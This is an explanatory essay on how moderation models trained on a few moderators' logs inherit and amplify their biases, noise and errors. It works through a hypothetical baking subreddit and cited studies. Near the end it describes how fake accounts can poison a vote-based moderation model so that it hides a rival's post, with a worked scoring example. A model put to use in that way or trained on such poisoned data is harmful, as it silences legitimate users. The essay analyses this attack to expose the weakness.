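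A team can sometimes reduce the disagreement itself. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two models judged the same post differently because one focused on hostility towards Christians and the other on crude language. If Ana and Ben disagree for a similar reason, they can agree on which rule takes priority. But if Ben is just more tolerant of sarcasm, rewriting the rules may not help much.

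The limit also depends on which comments the test includes. Suppose readers report 5% of comments, and Ana and Ben agree on 80% of those and 99.9% of the rest. They then agree on about 98.9% of all comments. A test on all comments would make their disagreement look negligible, even though they disagree on one in five reported comments.

A real log usually has only one human decision for each comment, so the limit that disagreement puts on a model's accuracy is hard to see in the test scores. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree on one in five of the 1,000 reported comments. If each handled a random half, a model could match at most 90% of the logged decisions on average, unless it could predict who would handle each comment. If Ana handled a random 90%, a perfect copy of Ana would match about 98% of the log, even though it would disagree with Ben as often as Ana does.

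## What does a model learn when one moderator supplies the record?

When one moderator takes most of the actions in a log, a model's score depends mainly on how predictable that moderator is, and a predictable moderator can still be wrong about what the community wants.

### Standard, bias and noise

Suppose the bakers' subreddit allows bread made in an air fryer. Ana doesn't consider an air fryer a proper oven, and removes every comment that mentions one. She also makes slips, for instance when she rushes through the last twenty comments before bed. The air-fryer removals are a bias, a consistent departure from the standard the community means to apply. The slips are noise, variation that follows no pattern.

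Let d(x) be how strongly Ana leans towards removing a comment x:

d(x) = s(x) + b(x) + ε

Here s(x) is how strongly the community's standard favours removal, b(x) is Ana's bias about comments of this kind, and ε is noise that averages zero. If Ana handles n similar comments, and the noise is independent from one to the next with variance σ², the average of d is s + b plus noise with variance σ²/n. With 100 comments, that variance is a hundredth of what it is with one. The bias is the same every time, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

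The log contains only her final decisions, but training on them has a similar effect. Suppose Ana removes a fraction q of one kind of comment. If a model gives all comments of that kind the same removal probability p, its average cross-entropy loss is lowest when p = q. If Ana removes 90% of clear insults and lets the rest through by mistake, the best prediction for a clear insult is 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the model removes all of them, so it doesn't repeat Ana's mistakes. Ana removes every air-fryer comment, so the model gives those a probability of 1.00 and removes them all too.

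Averaging removes Ana's slips only if the log has enough similar examples. Suppose she slips on one comment in ten, and a model follows the majority of her past decisions on similar comments. It will be wrong 10% of the time with one example, 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five. If the log has only one example of a rare violation and Ana slipped on it, the model learns the slip. A model that trains too long on a small log can also memorise individual slips.

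An experiment on toxicity judgements shows the limits of averaging. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate what percentage of a group, such as women, would find each of 120 online comments toxic. They compared the estimates with the own judgements of at least 50 members of that group. Averaging several people's estimates reduced the error quickly at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. The estimates tended to be too low, and averaging can't remove an error that they share. Likewise, averaging over a thousand of Ana's decisions can't remove the biases they share.

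Whether a mistake acts as noise or bias also depends on what else is in the data. Suppose Ana is harsher when she is tired, and she is usually tired at the hour when the Australian members post. The model receives their comments without the posting times, but it may still learn to be stricter with people who write "arvo" for "afternoon". It would then treat Australians as a prejudiced moderator would, even though Ana has nothing against them.

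### When a model of a judge beats the judge

Training removes some of the noise, so a model can in principle apply a person's standards more reliably than the person does. Psychologists tested this long before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used personality questionnaire results from 861 psychiatric patients whose doctors had diagnosed them as either neurotic or psychotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had looked at each patient's 11 scores and rated how psychotic the patient seemed.

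For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured how well the psychologists and their formulas each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. The formula did better than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 21 of 29 cases.

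An equation that Goldberg took from earlier research explains where the difference comes from:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ (0.46) measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. G (0.68 on average) measures how closely the psychologist's formula matches the best one. Rₛ (0.77 on average) measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow the psychologist's formula. C (0.08 on average) measures any useful judgement that the formula misses.

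The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency reduces the psychologist's accuracy to 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the judgement that the formula misses adds back about 0.05. The total of 0.29 is close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured, allowing for rounding and averages. So the psychologists knew something that their formulas left out, but they lost slightly more accuracy by being inconsistent than they gained from that knowledge.

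The formula does not correct a psychologist's wrong beliefs. If the psychologist gives too much weight to one score, the formula does too, and Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that misconceptions common to all the judges would survive in the same way. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, which was better than the typical formula. Averaging reduces individual quirks as well as slips, but it requires every psychologist to rate every patient.

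Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found a similar effect in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon in 1971. He argued that people follow valid principles badly, and that a formula extracts the principles. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, repeats his condition that the person's deviations from those principles must not be systematically related to the information they are judging. Deviations caused by headaches or boredom usually meet this condition, but those caused by Ana's dislike of air fryers don't, because the words "air fryer" are in the comment she is judging.

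Dawes then wrote "I was wrong" about his explanation. A research assistant had given the formulas random weights, making sure only that each factor counted in the right direction, and the random formulas did about as well as those based on experts. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the figures for Oregon. These are the correlations with the ratings that students later received from the faculty:

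| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Formula imitating the committee | 0.25 |
| Random weights (average) | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's own figure is uncertain because only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings. Still, a formula may beat a judge just by adding up a few sensible numbers consistently, using little of the judge's expertise.

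Later research supports the general effect but suggests it is small. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. Models of judges were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts. It was also 0.03 in the four tasks where the right answer was somebody's opinion, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25. Moderation is probably more like these four tasks than like tasks with an objective answer, such as predicting the temperature.

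The early studies also gave the person and the formula the same information. Dawes notes that a clinician may have other information that is hard to put into numbers, which these comparisons leave out. Moderators have such information too. If Ana lets a rude remark stand because the two members involved are old friends, a model that receives only the remark may average out her leniency as if it were a mistake.

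### The missing outcome

Goldberg could show that the formulas were better only because he had diagnoses that the 29 psychologists hadn't made. If he had scored the psychologists and the formulas against the psychologists' own ratings, each psychologist would have got a perfect 1 and the typical formula about 0.77, even though the formulas were more accurate.

A developer using Ana's log is in that position, because the only answers in it are hers. *GRADE*, a paper by Waters and Miikkulainen, describes the closest parallel in university admissions, a system they built for the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin. The system uses past admissions to predict how likely the committee is to admit each new applicant. That can save a committee a lot of reading, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the applicant will do well.

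Moderation has few outcomes that could serve the purpose a diagnosis does. A developer might check whether a thread turned hostile after Ana left a comment up, but when she removes a comment, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had stayed. Dawes had the same problem, since faculty could rate only admitted students. Successful appeals would reveal some of her mistakes, but many people don't appeal, and Ana may decide the appeals herself. The subreddit would probably have to create its own outcome, for example by having other members judge a sample of comments without seeing what Ana did.

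### How testing against Ana rewards her bias

Suppose Ana decides 1,000 cases. In 100 of them, the comment mentions an air fryer but breaks no rule, and she removes all 100. In the other 900 she has no bias but makes random mistakes 10% of the time, or 90 in total. Her decisions meet the community's standard in 810 cases, or 81%.

Suppose one model learns Ana's stable pattern, including the air-fryer removals, but not her slips. It is right on all 900 ordinary cases and wrong on the 100 about air fryers, so it meets the standard 90% of the time. It agrees with Ana on the 810 ordinary cases where she didn't slip and on all 100 air-fryer cases, or 91% of the time. A second model always meets the standard, but it agrees with Ana only when she is right, which is 81% of the time.

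| Who decides | Meets the community's standard | Agrees with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 81% | 100% |
| Model of Ana's stable pattern | 90% | 91% |
| Model that always meets the standard | 100% | 81% |

A developer who can test models only against Ana's decisions will choose the biased model over a perfect one, because the biased model scores comfortably higher. As in Goldberg's study, the biased model is still better than the person it copies.

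Collecting more cases won't change this. If Ana is biased on a share β of cases and slips on a share e of the rest, the perfect model agrees with her on (1 − β)(1 − e) of all cases, and the biased model agrees on (1 − β)(1 − e) + β. The biased model therefore scores higher by β, however large the test is, and its lead grows as Ana becomes more biased.

Asking Ana to judge the same cases again wouldn't reveal the bias either. If her slips are independent each time, she gives the same answer twice on 82% of the ordinary cases and all of the air-fryer cases, or about 84% overall. The developer would learn how noisy her decisions are, but those on air fryers would look the most reliable.

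Ana's bias can also defeat the purpose of a high removal threshold. Ana removes 90% of the ordinary comments that break a rule, so a well-calibrated model gives those a removal probability of 0.90 and gives air-fryer comments 1.00. If the community sets the threshold at 0.95, the model will remove only the air-fryer comments. All of its removals will be wrong, even though its precision on a test against Ana's decisions will be 100%. Real probabilities are much messier, but a model may well be most confident where a moderator makes no exceptions.

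### Models of individual annotators

Researchers who collect labels from many people have worried about this for years. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language-understanding datasets in which a few paid workers had written most of the examples. Telling BERT which worker wrote each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on one dataset and from 82.9% to 84.5% on another. The 1.7-point gain on the third could have been chance.

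The researchers then tested BERT on examples by workers who had contributed nothing to the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower for five small groups of such workers than on a random test set of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. The unseen workers' examples might just have been harder, so the researchers moved some of a prolific worker's examples into the training data. On two of the datasets, accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that BERT had needed to learn the worker's habits as well as the task.

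BERT is now a very old model, and these workers wrote the examples, whereas Ana only judges comments that other people wrote. Her habits can affect the labels but not the wording of the comments. Geva and colleagues' recommendation to test a model on people who didn't supply its training data still applies, but a log of only Ana's decisions includes no other moderators to test on.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people of qualities such as the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. Some versions of the model also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and others received an ID number for each rater.

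The personal details helped a little and the ID number helped much more. Neither made much difference for people whose ratings the model hadn't trained on. The details helped mainly when only one person in the test data had a particular combination, which then worked like an ID number. The model had therefore learned the habits of particular people and very little about how, say, older people rate comments. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that a model can learn how someone labels without making clear what governs their choices.

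Other recent work suggests that copying a particular person is getting easier. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that predicts an individual's ratings, and reports that including the person's past ratings in the prompt was crucial. Fine-tuning also helped on the larger datasets. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), a Llama model without fine-tuning was the worst of those compared at predicting people's ratings, and fine-tuning with LoRA improved it substantially. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, mentions a method that generates a separate LoRA correction for each person.

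The amount of data per person is still an obstacle. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) notes that training a separate model for each person is often impractical, and that some people label far more examples than others. In a moderation team, the busiest moderator is therefore usually the easiest for a model to copy.

Unlike Ana's subreddit, these studies had data from many people, and the model could learn who had given each rating. If one person rates all jokes about cats as offensive and nobody else does, the model can attribute this to that person. In a log made by Ana alone, every row has her name, so the name doesn't help with prediction. The model can only attribute her habits to the content of the comments, so it learns that mentioning air fryers breaks the rules.

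### The case for one judge

Relying on a single moderator has advantages. Ana's decisions may be odd, but members can learn what to expect. With several moderators, whether a joke is removed can depend on who is on duty. A model of Ana would apply her standards at any hour.

One person can also have a clear idea of what a forum is for. Suppose someone on a baking forum posts every week that beginners should weigh their flour. It's good advice, so readers vote it up, and after a year the front page is mostly about flour. A moderator with a decent memory could remove the repeats and make the forum more useful, even if they sometimes removed a good post by mistake. This wouldn't take exceptional judgement. Voting doesn't do it well because each reader votes on one post at a time.

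Some members would object that new advice isn't necessarily better. People often need to hear something several times before they act on it, and a forum that discusses only new ideas can become very hard to join for anyone who hasn't been reading it for years. This disagreement is about whom the forum is for. A single moderator settles it by picking a side, which works well if the members accept the choice.

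Sharing moderation among many users also has risks. Some question-and-answer sites give users more moderation powers as they collect votes. This spreads the work, but the site's standards may drift towards the tastes of people who are good at collecting votes. Experienced users may also become too quick to close open-ended questions, which can make the site tidier but less interesting.

Accountability is another argument for having one moderator. If Ana makes all the decisions, members know whom to complain to, and she can't blame a colleague. But that only helps if members have a way to overrule or replace her. A model also makes it harder to hold Ana accountable, because she can truthfully say that she never saw the comment it removed. To preserve accountability, she would have to take responsibility for the model's decisions and probably review complaints about them.

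One moderator may be enough for a small forum where people mostly behave. Busy sites usually need more, but one person can still set the standard while others apply it. Christiano's virtual moderation took this approach, with a trusted moderator setting the standard.

A community that makes that choice also changes what counts as a bias. Suppose the members agree that Ana's settled judgement is their standard, as readers of a personal blog might. Then b(x) is zero by definition, and air fryers are against the rules because Ana says so. In the 1,000 cases, Ana now meets the standard 91% of the time, and the model of her stable pattern meets it every time. Testing that model against Ana is then reasonable, since the two disagree only when she slips.

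The argument is much weaker if Ana supplied most of the log just because she had the most free time. In that case nobody decided that her opinions should be the standard, and many members may not know what they are.

### Policy or preference?

Even a perfect record of Ana's decisions can't show which of her habits reflect the community's policy. Her leaning depends on the sum s(x) + b(x), and many combinations of s(x) and b(x) give the same sum. She would remove air-fryer comments if the standard strongly favoured removing them and she had no bias, but also if the standard allowed them and she had a strong bias against them. Both explanations fit every decision in the log equally well, so another 10,000 decisions by Ana wouldn't help distinguish them.

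If the moderators agreed in a private chat last year to send air-fryer questions to another subreddit, Ana's removals of those questions are policy, and a model should copy them. If they didn't, the removals are only her preference. She might give "off-topic" as the reason in either case, and sincerely believe it.

Evidence from outside Ana's record can help. A dated note of the agreement would nearly settle the question. If Ben also removes air-fryer comments, policy becomes a more likely explanation, although he may simply share her dislike or have learned from watching her. If he approves them, the team at least knows there is something to discuss. It is also worth asking Ana, who may remember the agreement or realise while answering that there never was one.

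A record can be just as unclear about how Ana's standards changed. Suppose she handled 500 sarcastic jokes in the spring and removed 80% of them, then another 500 in the autumn and removed 20%. A model that doesn't receive the dates learns from 500 removals and 500 approvals, and gives a new joke a removal probability of 0.50. It would learn the same probability if Ana had decided every case by tossing a coin. Always approving such jokes would match her current decisions 80% of the time.

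The developer could train only on the autumn decisions, which would help with jokes but discard half the examples of everything else, including rare violations such as publishing someone's address, on which Ana's view hasn't changed. Giving recent decisions more weight is a compromise, but the right weight depends on how quickly her standards change, which probably varies by kind of comment.

Dates would show that Ana removed fewer jokes, but the reason could still be unclear. She may have mellowed, or the team may have relaxed a rule. Or AutoModerator may have started catching the cruellest jokes before they reached her, so that she saw only the mild ones. In that case, her standards would be the same as in the spring. A model trained on her autumn decisions would learn that sarcastic jokes are usually fine, and if someone later switched off the filter, the model might let the cruel ones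 through.

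## How do the errors and biases of a few moderators spread?

Suppose Ana now has two colleagues, Ben and Cleo, who both think an air fryer counts as an oven. They would outvote her, but moderators rarely vote on such things. A model trained on the team's log may still remove every comment about air fryers, and may keep doing so after Ana leaves.

### One busy moderator

Ana takes 70% of the team's actions, Ben 20% and Cleo 10%. Ana removes every air-fryer comment she handles, and the other two approve every one of theirs. The log's removal rate for these comments is an average weighted by workload:

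removal rate = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃r₃

Here a₁ is Ana's share of the actions and r₁ is the share of air-fryer comments she removes. a₂ and r₂ are the same quantities for Ben, and a₃ and r₃ for Cleo. The log's removal rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0, or 70%. If all three did equal work, it would be 33%. The rate therefore depends on how the work is divided as well as on what the team thinks.

A real log could overrepresent Ana's view even more, because a removal always creates an entry and leaving a comment alone doesn't. If Ben and Cleo formally approve only half of the air-fryer comments they see, 100 such comments produce 70 removals and 15 approvals, so 82% of the logged decisions are removals.

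Bots have a similar effect on real logs. In Guo and Caine's data, bots took 24% of the actions, but 76.4% of those were removals, compared with 29.3% of human moderators' actions. Bots therefore made about 46% of all removals. If a developer takes the removals from such a log and uses never-reviewed comments as the acceptable examples, nearly half of the "remove" labels come from software.

How much the choice of labellers matters depends on how much they differ. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. About 56% of the workers were men and 29% were women, and the rest didn't say or chose another answer. The researchers trained ten simple classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested them on new comments. These are the shares of toxic comments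 that the classifiers caught:

| Trained on | Tested on men's ratings | Tested on women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Training on women's ratings instead of men's made a difference of one percentage point. Both kinds of classifier matched women's judgements less well than men's, perhaps because the women agreed with each other slightly less than the men did. The gap came from how many toxic comments the classifiers missed, since they recognised acceptable comments about equally well in both tests. Binns and colleagues instead interpret it as more false alarms on comments that women found acceptable.

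This is mildly reassuring about men and women as groups, but we can't infer much about Ana from it. Each training label was the average of ten ratings, which would have cancelled out most personal quirks, whereas Ana's decision about an air fryer isn't averaged with anyone else's.

### A threshold turns a tendency into a rule

A well-trained model would learn the 70% and give each air-fryer comment a removal probability of 0.70. If the community removes everything above 0.5, it would remove all of them. Members would lose the 30% chance they had of getting a more tolerant moderator.

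The effect can go either way, depending on the threshold and on how much of the work Ana does:

| Ana's share of the actions | Removed by the three moderators | Removed by a model, threshold 0.5 | Removed by a model, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 85% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

If Ana's share of the actions rises from 45% to 55%, perhaps because Ben has less time to moderate, the model goes from allowing every air-fryer comment to removing every one. A higher threshold makes this less likely, but it also lets through more of the comments that all three moderators would remove.

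Small biases can grow in the same way. Suppose a team removes 45% of heated comments that share its politics and 55% of equally heated comments that oppose them. The team's members might never notice the ten-point gap. But if the model can detect from the text which side a comment is on, a threshold of 0.5 makes it keep all of the first group and remove all of the second.

### Political bias in removals

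There is evidence that moderators have such biases. Justin Huang and two colleagues at the University of Michigan studied more than 600 million Reddit comments (Çıtak, 2024, *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*). Huang told Godfrey (2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*) that moderators in over a hundred communities were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. Users and moderators in these communities leaned left on average, as Reddit does, but Huang said biased removal was not limited to one side.

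It's hard to tell from logs alone why this happens. People who argue against a subreddit's majority may get angrier or attract more reports, so moderators might remove more of their comments without any political motive. An experiment described in Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* makes it less likely that this explains the whole gap. Participants who strongly identified with a cause deleted about 13–18% more of the comments that opposed their side than of those that supported it. Among participants who identified with it more weakly, the difference was 0–9%. A comment's view seemed to matter more than its offensiveness.

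If people with strong political commitments are more willing to spend time moderating a political forum, a team's most biased moderators could easily be its busiest. The effects of workload and thresholds would then combine, though neither study tested this.

### Dialect

The clearest measurements of a model magnifying its labellers' bias concern dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. They trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The tweets came from a search for terms on a hate-speech list, and the workers had labelled 77% of them offensive.

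The researchers then tested the classifier on held-out tweets that the workers had not considered offensive. It wrongly labelled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. The classifier's labels were therefore harsher on the dialect than the workers' own labels.

The overall accuracy would have hidden this, since it was higher for African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. The classifier got 5.7% of the tweets in the dialect wrong. If those errors included 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets, then the workers had labelled at most 5.7/46.3, or about 12%, of the tweets in the dialect as inoffensive. The classifier could therefore get a high score by treating the dialect as a sign of offence, much as a model could treat "air fryer" as a sign of a broken rule.

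A classifier trained on a second collection, of about 100,000 tweets, had a similar gap, wrongly labeling 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

Some of the bias was already in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new groups of workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text rated tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. The share was 33.1% when workers were also told the likely dialect, and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that people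 misjudge unfamiliar speech. A small team of moderators with similar backgrounds could make the same mistake.

Labellers' opinions also affect their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such evidence, reports that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that the toxicity tool Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these people's ratings than to other people's.

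All of these classifiers are old, and crowd workers labelled their data, so the numbers don't apply to a current language model trained on a subreddit's log. The concern remains, though. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to dialect, cites research published in *Nature* in 2024 that found language models make covertly racist decisions based on how people write. Perspective once scored "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. A current model would probably know that the first is a harmless way to say the second, but if moderators have regularly removed such comments, fine-tuning teaches the model to remove them anyway.

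### From 5% of comments to all of them

Ana can read only a small part of what people write. Suppose members post 1,000 harmless comments about air fryers in a year, and she sees 5% of them and removes all 50. A model that has learned her habit and sees every comment removes all 1,000. Its judgement is no worse than Ana's, but it makes 20 times as many wrong removals. In general, replacing a moderator who sees a share v of the comments with a model that sees everything multiplies the removals by 1/v.

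Good removals increase in the same way, which is why communities want a model. The Crossmod test suggested that moderators miss many comments they would want to remove. But mistakes may increase faster than good removals. Most of the comments Ana reviewed had been reported, and the other 95% of comments are milder on average, so a larger share of the model's removals there could be wrong.

Members would also experience the model's bias differently from Ana's. Someone who posts ten comments about air fryers has a 40% chance of losing at least one to Ana, but will probably lose only that one, and can still discuss recipes with other air fryer owners. When the model takes over, comments about air fryers disappear. Ben and Cleo are also less likely to notice the bias, because there are no surviving comments to make them wonder what happened to the rest.

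Software can reach much further than people do. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) counts the explanations that moderators and bots on Reddit posted after removing something. About 80,000 moderators using their personal accounts wrote 1.07 million explanations, or roughly 13 each, while 967 bot accounts posted 10.2 million, or about 10,500 each, in more than 50,000 subreddits. These bots mostly enforced simple requirements, such as a minimum account age, where a mistake is usually easy to spot, but a mistaken judgement about sarcasm would be much harder to notice.

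### Mistakes that return as labels

A model's decisions can enter the log along with the moderators' decisions. Suppose the model wrongly removes 100 air-fryer comments. Ben and Cleo have time to check a third of them, and they reverse nine in ten of those, or 30 in total. The other 70 stay in the log as removals. If a developer retrains the model on this log, it learns from a 70% removal rate for air-fryer comments, the same rate that Ana's decisions gave it before. The new model removes the next 100 too, even if Ana has retired by then.

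Let r be the share of wrong removals that reviewers reverse, and t the model's threshold. If the new log contains only the model's removals and the reversals, the next model repeats the mistake whenever

1 − r > t

With a threshold of 0.5, reviewers need to reverse at least half of the wrong removals to stop the cycle. With a threshold of 0.8, they need to reverse only a fifth, so the 30 reversals would have been enough. The team's accuracy matters less here than how much it checks. Ben and Cleo were right about 90% of the comments they checked but still failed to correct the model.

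The mistakes also make the model look better than it is. A test drawn from the same log would count 70 of the 100 wrong removals as correct.

Developers can avoid most of this by leaving out removals that no person has checked. In the example, that would leave about 30 approvals and 3 removals, a removal rate of 9%. But this works only if the log records which decisions the model made and which of those a moderator confirmed.

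Keyword filters have already put many such mistakes into real logs. *The Gray Area* describes several of these filters, including the one that found "tren" in "entrenched". In another example, AutoModerator removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" because a filter against racism included the word "europoor". The writer was joking about being European. Moderators reversed the removal, so the final label is right.

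In political subreddits, filters for words such as "idiot" and "insane" removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and moderators there rarely objected. Only some communities corrected this kind of mistake. A model trained on removals from the others learns that calling oneself an idiot breaks the rules.

Uncorrected bot decisions push a model towards removing too much. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95.5% of the time, whereas human moderators who acted first approved the comment 68.7% of the time.

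### Do reviewers defer to the model?

The calculation above assumed that Ben and Cleo judge each comment as they would have without the model. If they would reverse 90% of the wrong removals on their own, but accept the model's decision half the time without thinking about it, they reverse only 45%. With a threshold of 0.5, that isn't enough to stop the cycle even if they check every removal.

There is little direct evidence on moderators. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier research that found moderators relying too much on algorithms' suggestions. In its own experiment, 50 participants judged disputes between customers and businesses from Dianping, a Chinese review site. Half of them also received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, but that the researchers had prepared in advance from real moderators' judgements.

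Without suggestions, several features of a dispute, such as a threat of punishment or an offer of compensation, made participants favour the business. The suggestions reduced most of these biases. One participant said the listed points of conflict made it easier to compare the two sides' logic without being swayed by technical terms.

But the suggestions strengthened participants' tendency to side with the business when someone cited a law or a platform rule. In these cases, support for the business was 8.3 percentage points higher among participants who received suggestions than among those who didn't. Participants who received suggestions also became more trusting of statements that cited a source. One assumed the AI had verified the citations, and trusted them even if the link didn't work.

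This is fairly encouraging about good suggestions, since people used them to think more carefully. It doesn't show what would happen with bad ones, because the researchers made sure the suggestions were good. A forum moderator with 200 items in the queue may also give each one less thought than a participant in an experiment would. The misplaced trust in citations is more worrying for moderation, because a model that names Rule 2 with every removal might seem to have checked the rule.

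### Finding violations only where the model looks

A model can create a feedback loop even if moderators make every decision correctly, because it can influence which comments they read. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied such a loop with a simple model of police patrols. Each day, one officer visits one of two areas. An urn contains red balls for one area and black balls for the other, and the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the officer goes. The ball then goes back in, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in too, which makes a visit to the same area more likely the next day.

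Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The officer's time should be divided evenly, but early luck determines the long-run division, and every division is equally likely, including one that sends the officer to the same area almost every day. If the crime rates are instead 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all the time in the second area, even though a fair division would be 47.6% to 52.4%.

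Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because people can report a crime no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the second area 53.6% of the officer's time, which is only slightly too much. This result relies on the generous assumption that residents report crimes in proportion to how many there are.

In Ana's subreddit, the two areas could be threads about air fryers and threads about sourdough. A model chooses which comments moderators should read, the moderators remove the violations they find, and the model learns from those removals where to look next. Commenters in the sourdough threads may be nearly as rude as those in the air fryer threads, but if no moderator reads the sourdough threads, the log contains no evidence of it. Reports from readers would limit the damage, as they do with crime, unless the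 team routinely reads only what the model recommends.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding discoveries in proportion to how much attention an area received. If air-fryer threads get 90% of the reviews, the developer discards 90% of the violations found there and 10% of those found in sourdough threads. The remaining counts reflect how common violations are in each. In a simulation based on drug use in two districts of Oakland, the correct share of police for the busier district was 56.7%. The uncorrected urn model assigned it 100%, while the corrected one settled close to the correct share.

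This corrects for where people looked, but not for how they judged. The researchers assumed that officers discover crime at its true rate. If Ana counts harmless air-fryer comments as violations, the correction would leave those judgments unchanged.

### How habits reach other communities

When communities share a model, one community's decisions can affect moderation in the others. Suppose ten baking subreddits pool their logs to train a model. Ana's is the busiest and supplies 600 of the 1,000 decisions about air fryers, all removals. The other nine approved all of their 400. The pooled removal rate is 60%, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model removes air-fryer comments in all ten subreddits, including the nine whose moderators had always approved them. Including each comment's subreddit in the model's input would let it learn the difference, but that doesn't help a new subreddit with no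 decisions in the log.

MoMoE, which applies models from seven subreddits to 30 others, shows how much influence one community can have. In one version, a classifier estimates how likely a new comment is to come from each of the seven communities, and these probabilities become the models' weights. A model with a weight above 0.5 determines the result, even if the other six all give the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues report that a single model determined the result in this way in 72.7% of predictions. The model trained on r/AskReddit did so most often, in 23.1% of cases. The removals that r/AskReddit's moderators made in 2016 and 2017 could therefore determine what people may write in a subreddit they don't moderate.

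The moderation habits borrowed from other communities suited some communities much better than others. Across the Llama versions, F1 ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch. Another version weighted each model by how closely the comment resembled comments from that model's community. This spread the influence more evenly, so at least three models had to contribute in 87% of predictions. Goyal and colleagues warn that their Reddit labels may contain the biases of particular communities, and suggest that other researchers audit the models or retrain them on different labels.

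Moderators' errors and biases can also spread between platforms. Perspective grew partly out of the Wikipedia ratings that Binns and colleagues used, and by 2017 the *New York Times* was using it to moderate readers' comments. The dialect bias also carried over when Sap and colleagues applied their first classifier to a separate collection of 56 million tweets. The classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. Interpreting this difference as bias assumes that the two groups' tweets were about equally offensive, which the researchers could not check at that scale.

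People will also find it harder to get a bias corrected when it comes from another subreddit's moderator. Members of Ana's subreddit can ask her why she objects to air fryers, but members of other subreddits would be complaining to moderators who never made the decision and may not know where it came from.

### Teaching a model to remove someone else's comments

Some people would try to bias the model on purpose. When Paul Christiano proposed virtual moderation, in which a model predicts a trusted moderator's decisions from readers' votes, a commenter described a simple attack. Someone creates several fake accounts, then finds or posts comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The accounts vote on these comments in a fixed pattern, such as one always voting up and another always voting down. The model learns that the pattern predicts removal, and the attacker can then use it against any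 comment they dislike.

The weighted sum from Christiano's proposal shows how this works. The first account votes up comments that the moderator hides, so training gives it a negative weight, say −0.9. The second votes the same comments down, so it gets a weight of 0.9. Now a rival baker posts a good recipe, and ten honest readers with weights of 0.1 vote it up. The attacker's first account votes it up and the second votes it down:

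score = 10 × 0.1 + (−0.9) × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

The score is negative, so the forum hides the recipe.

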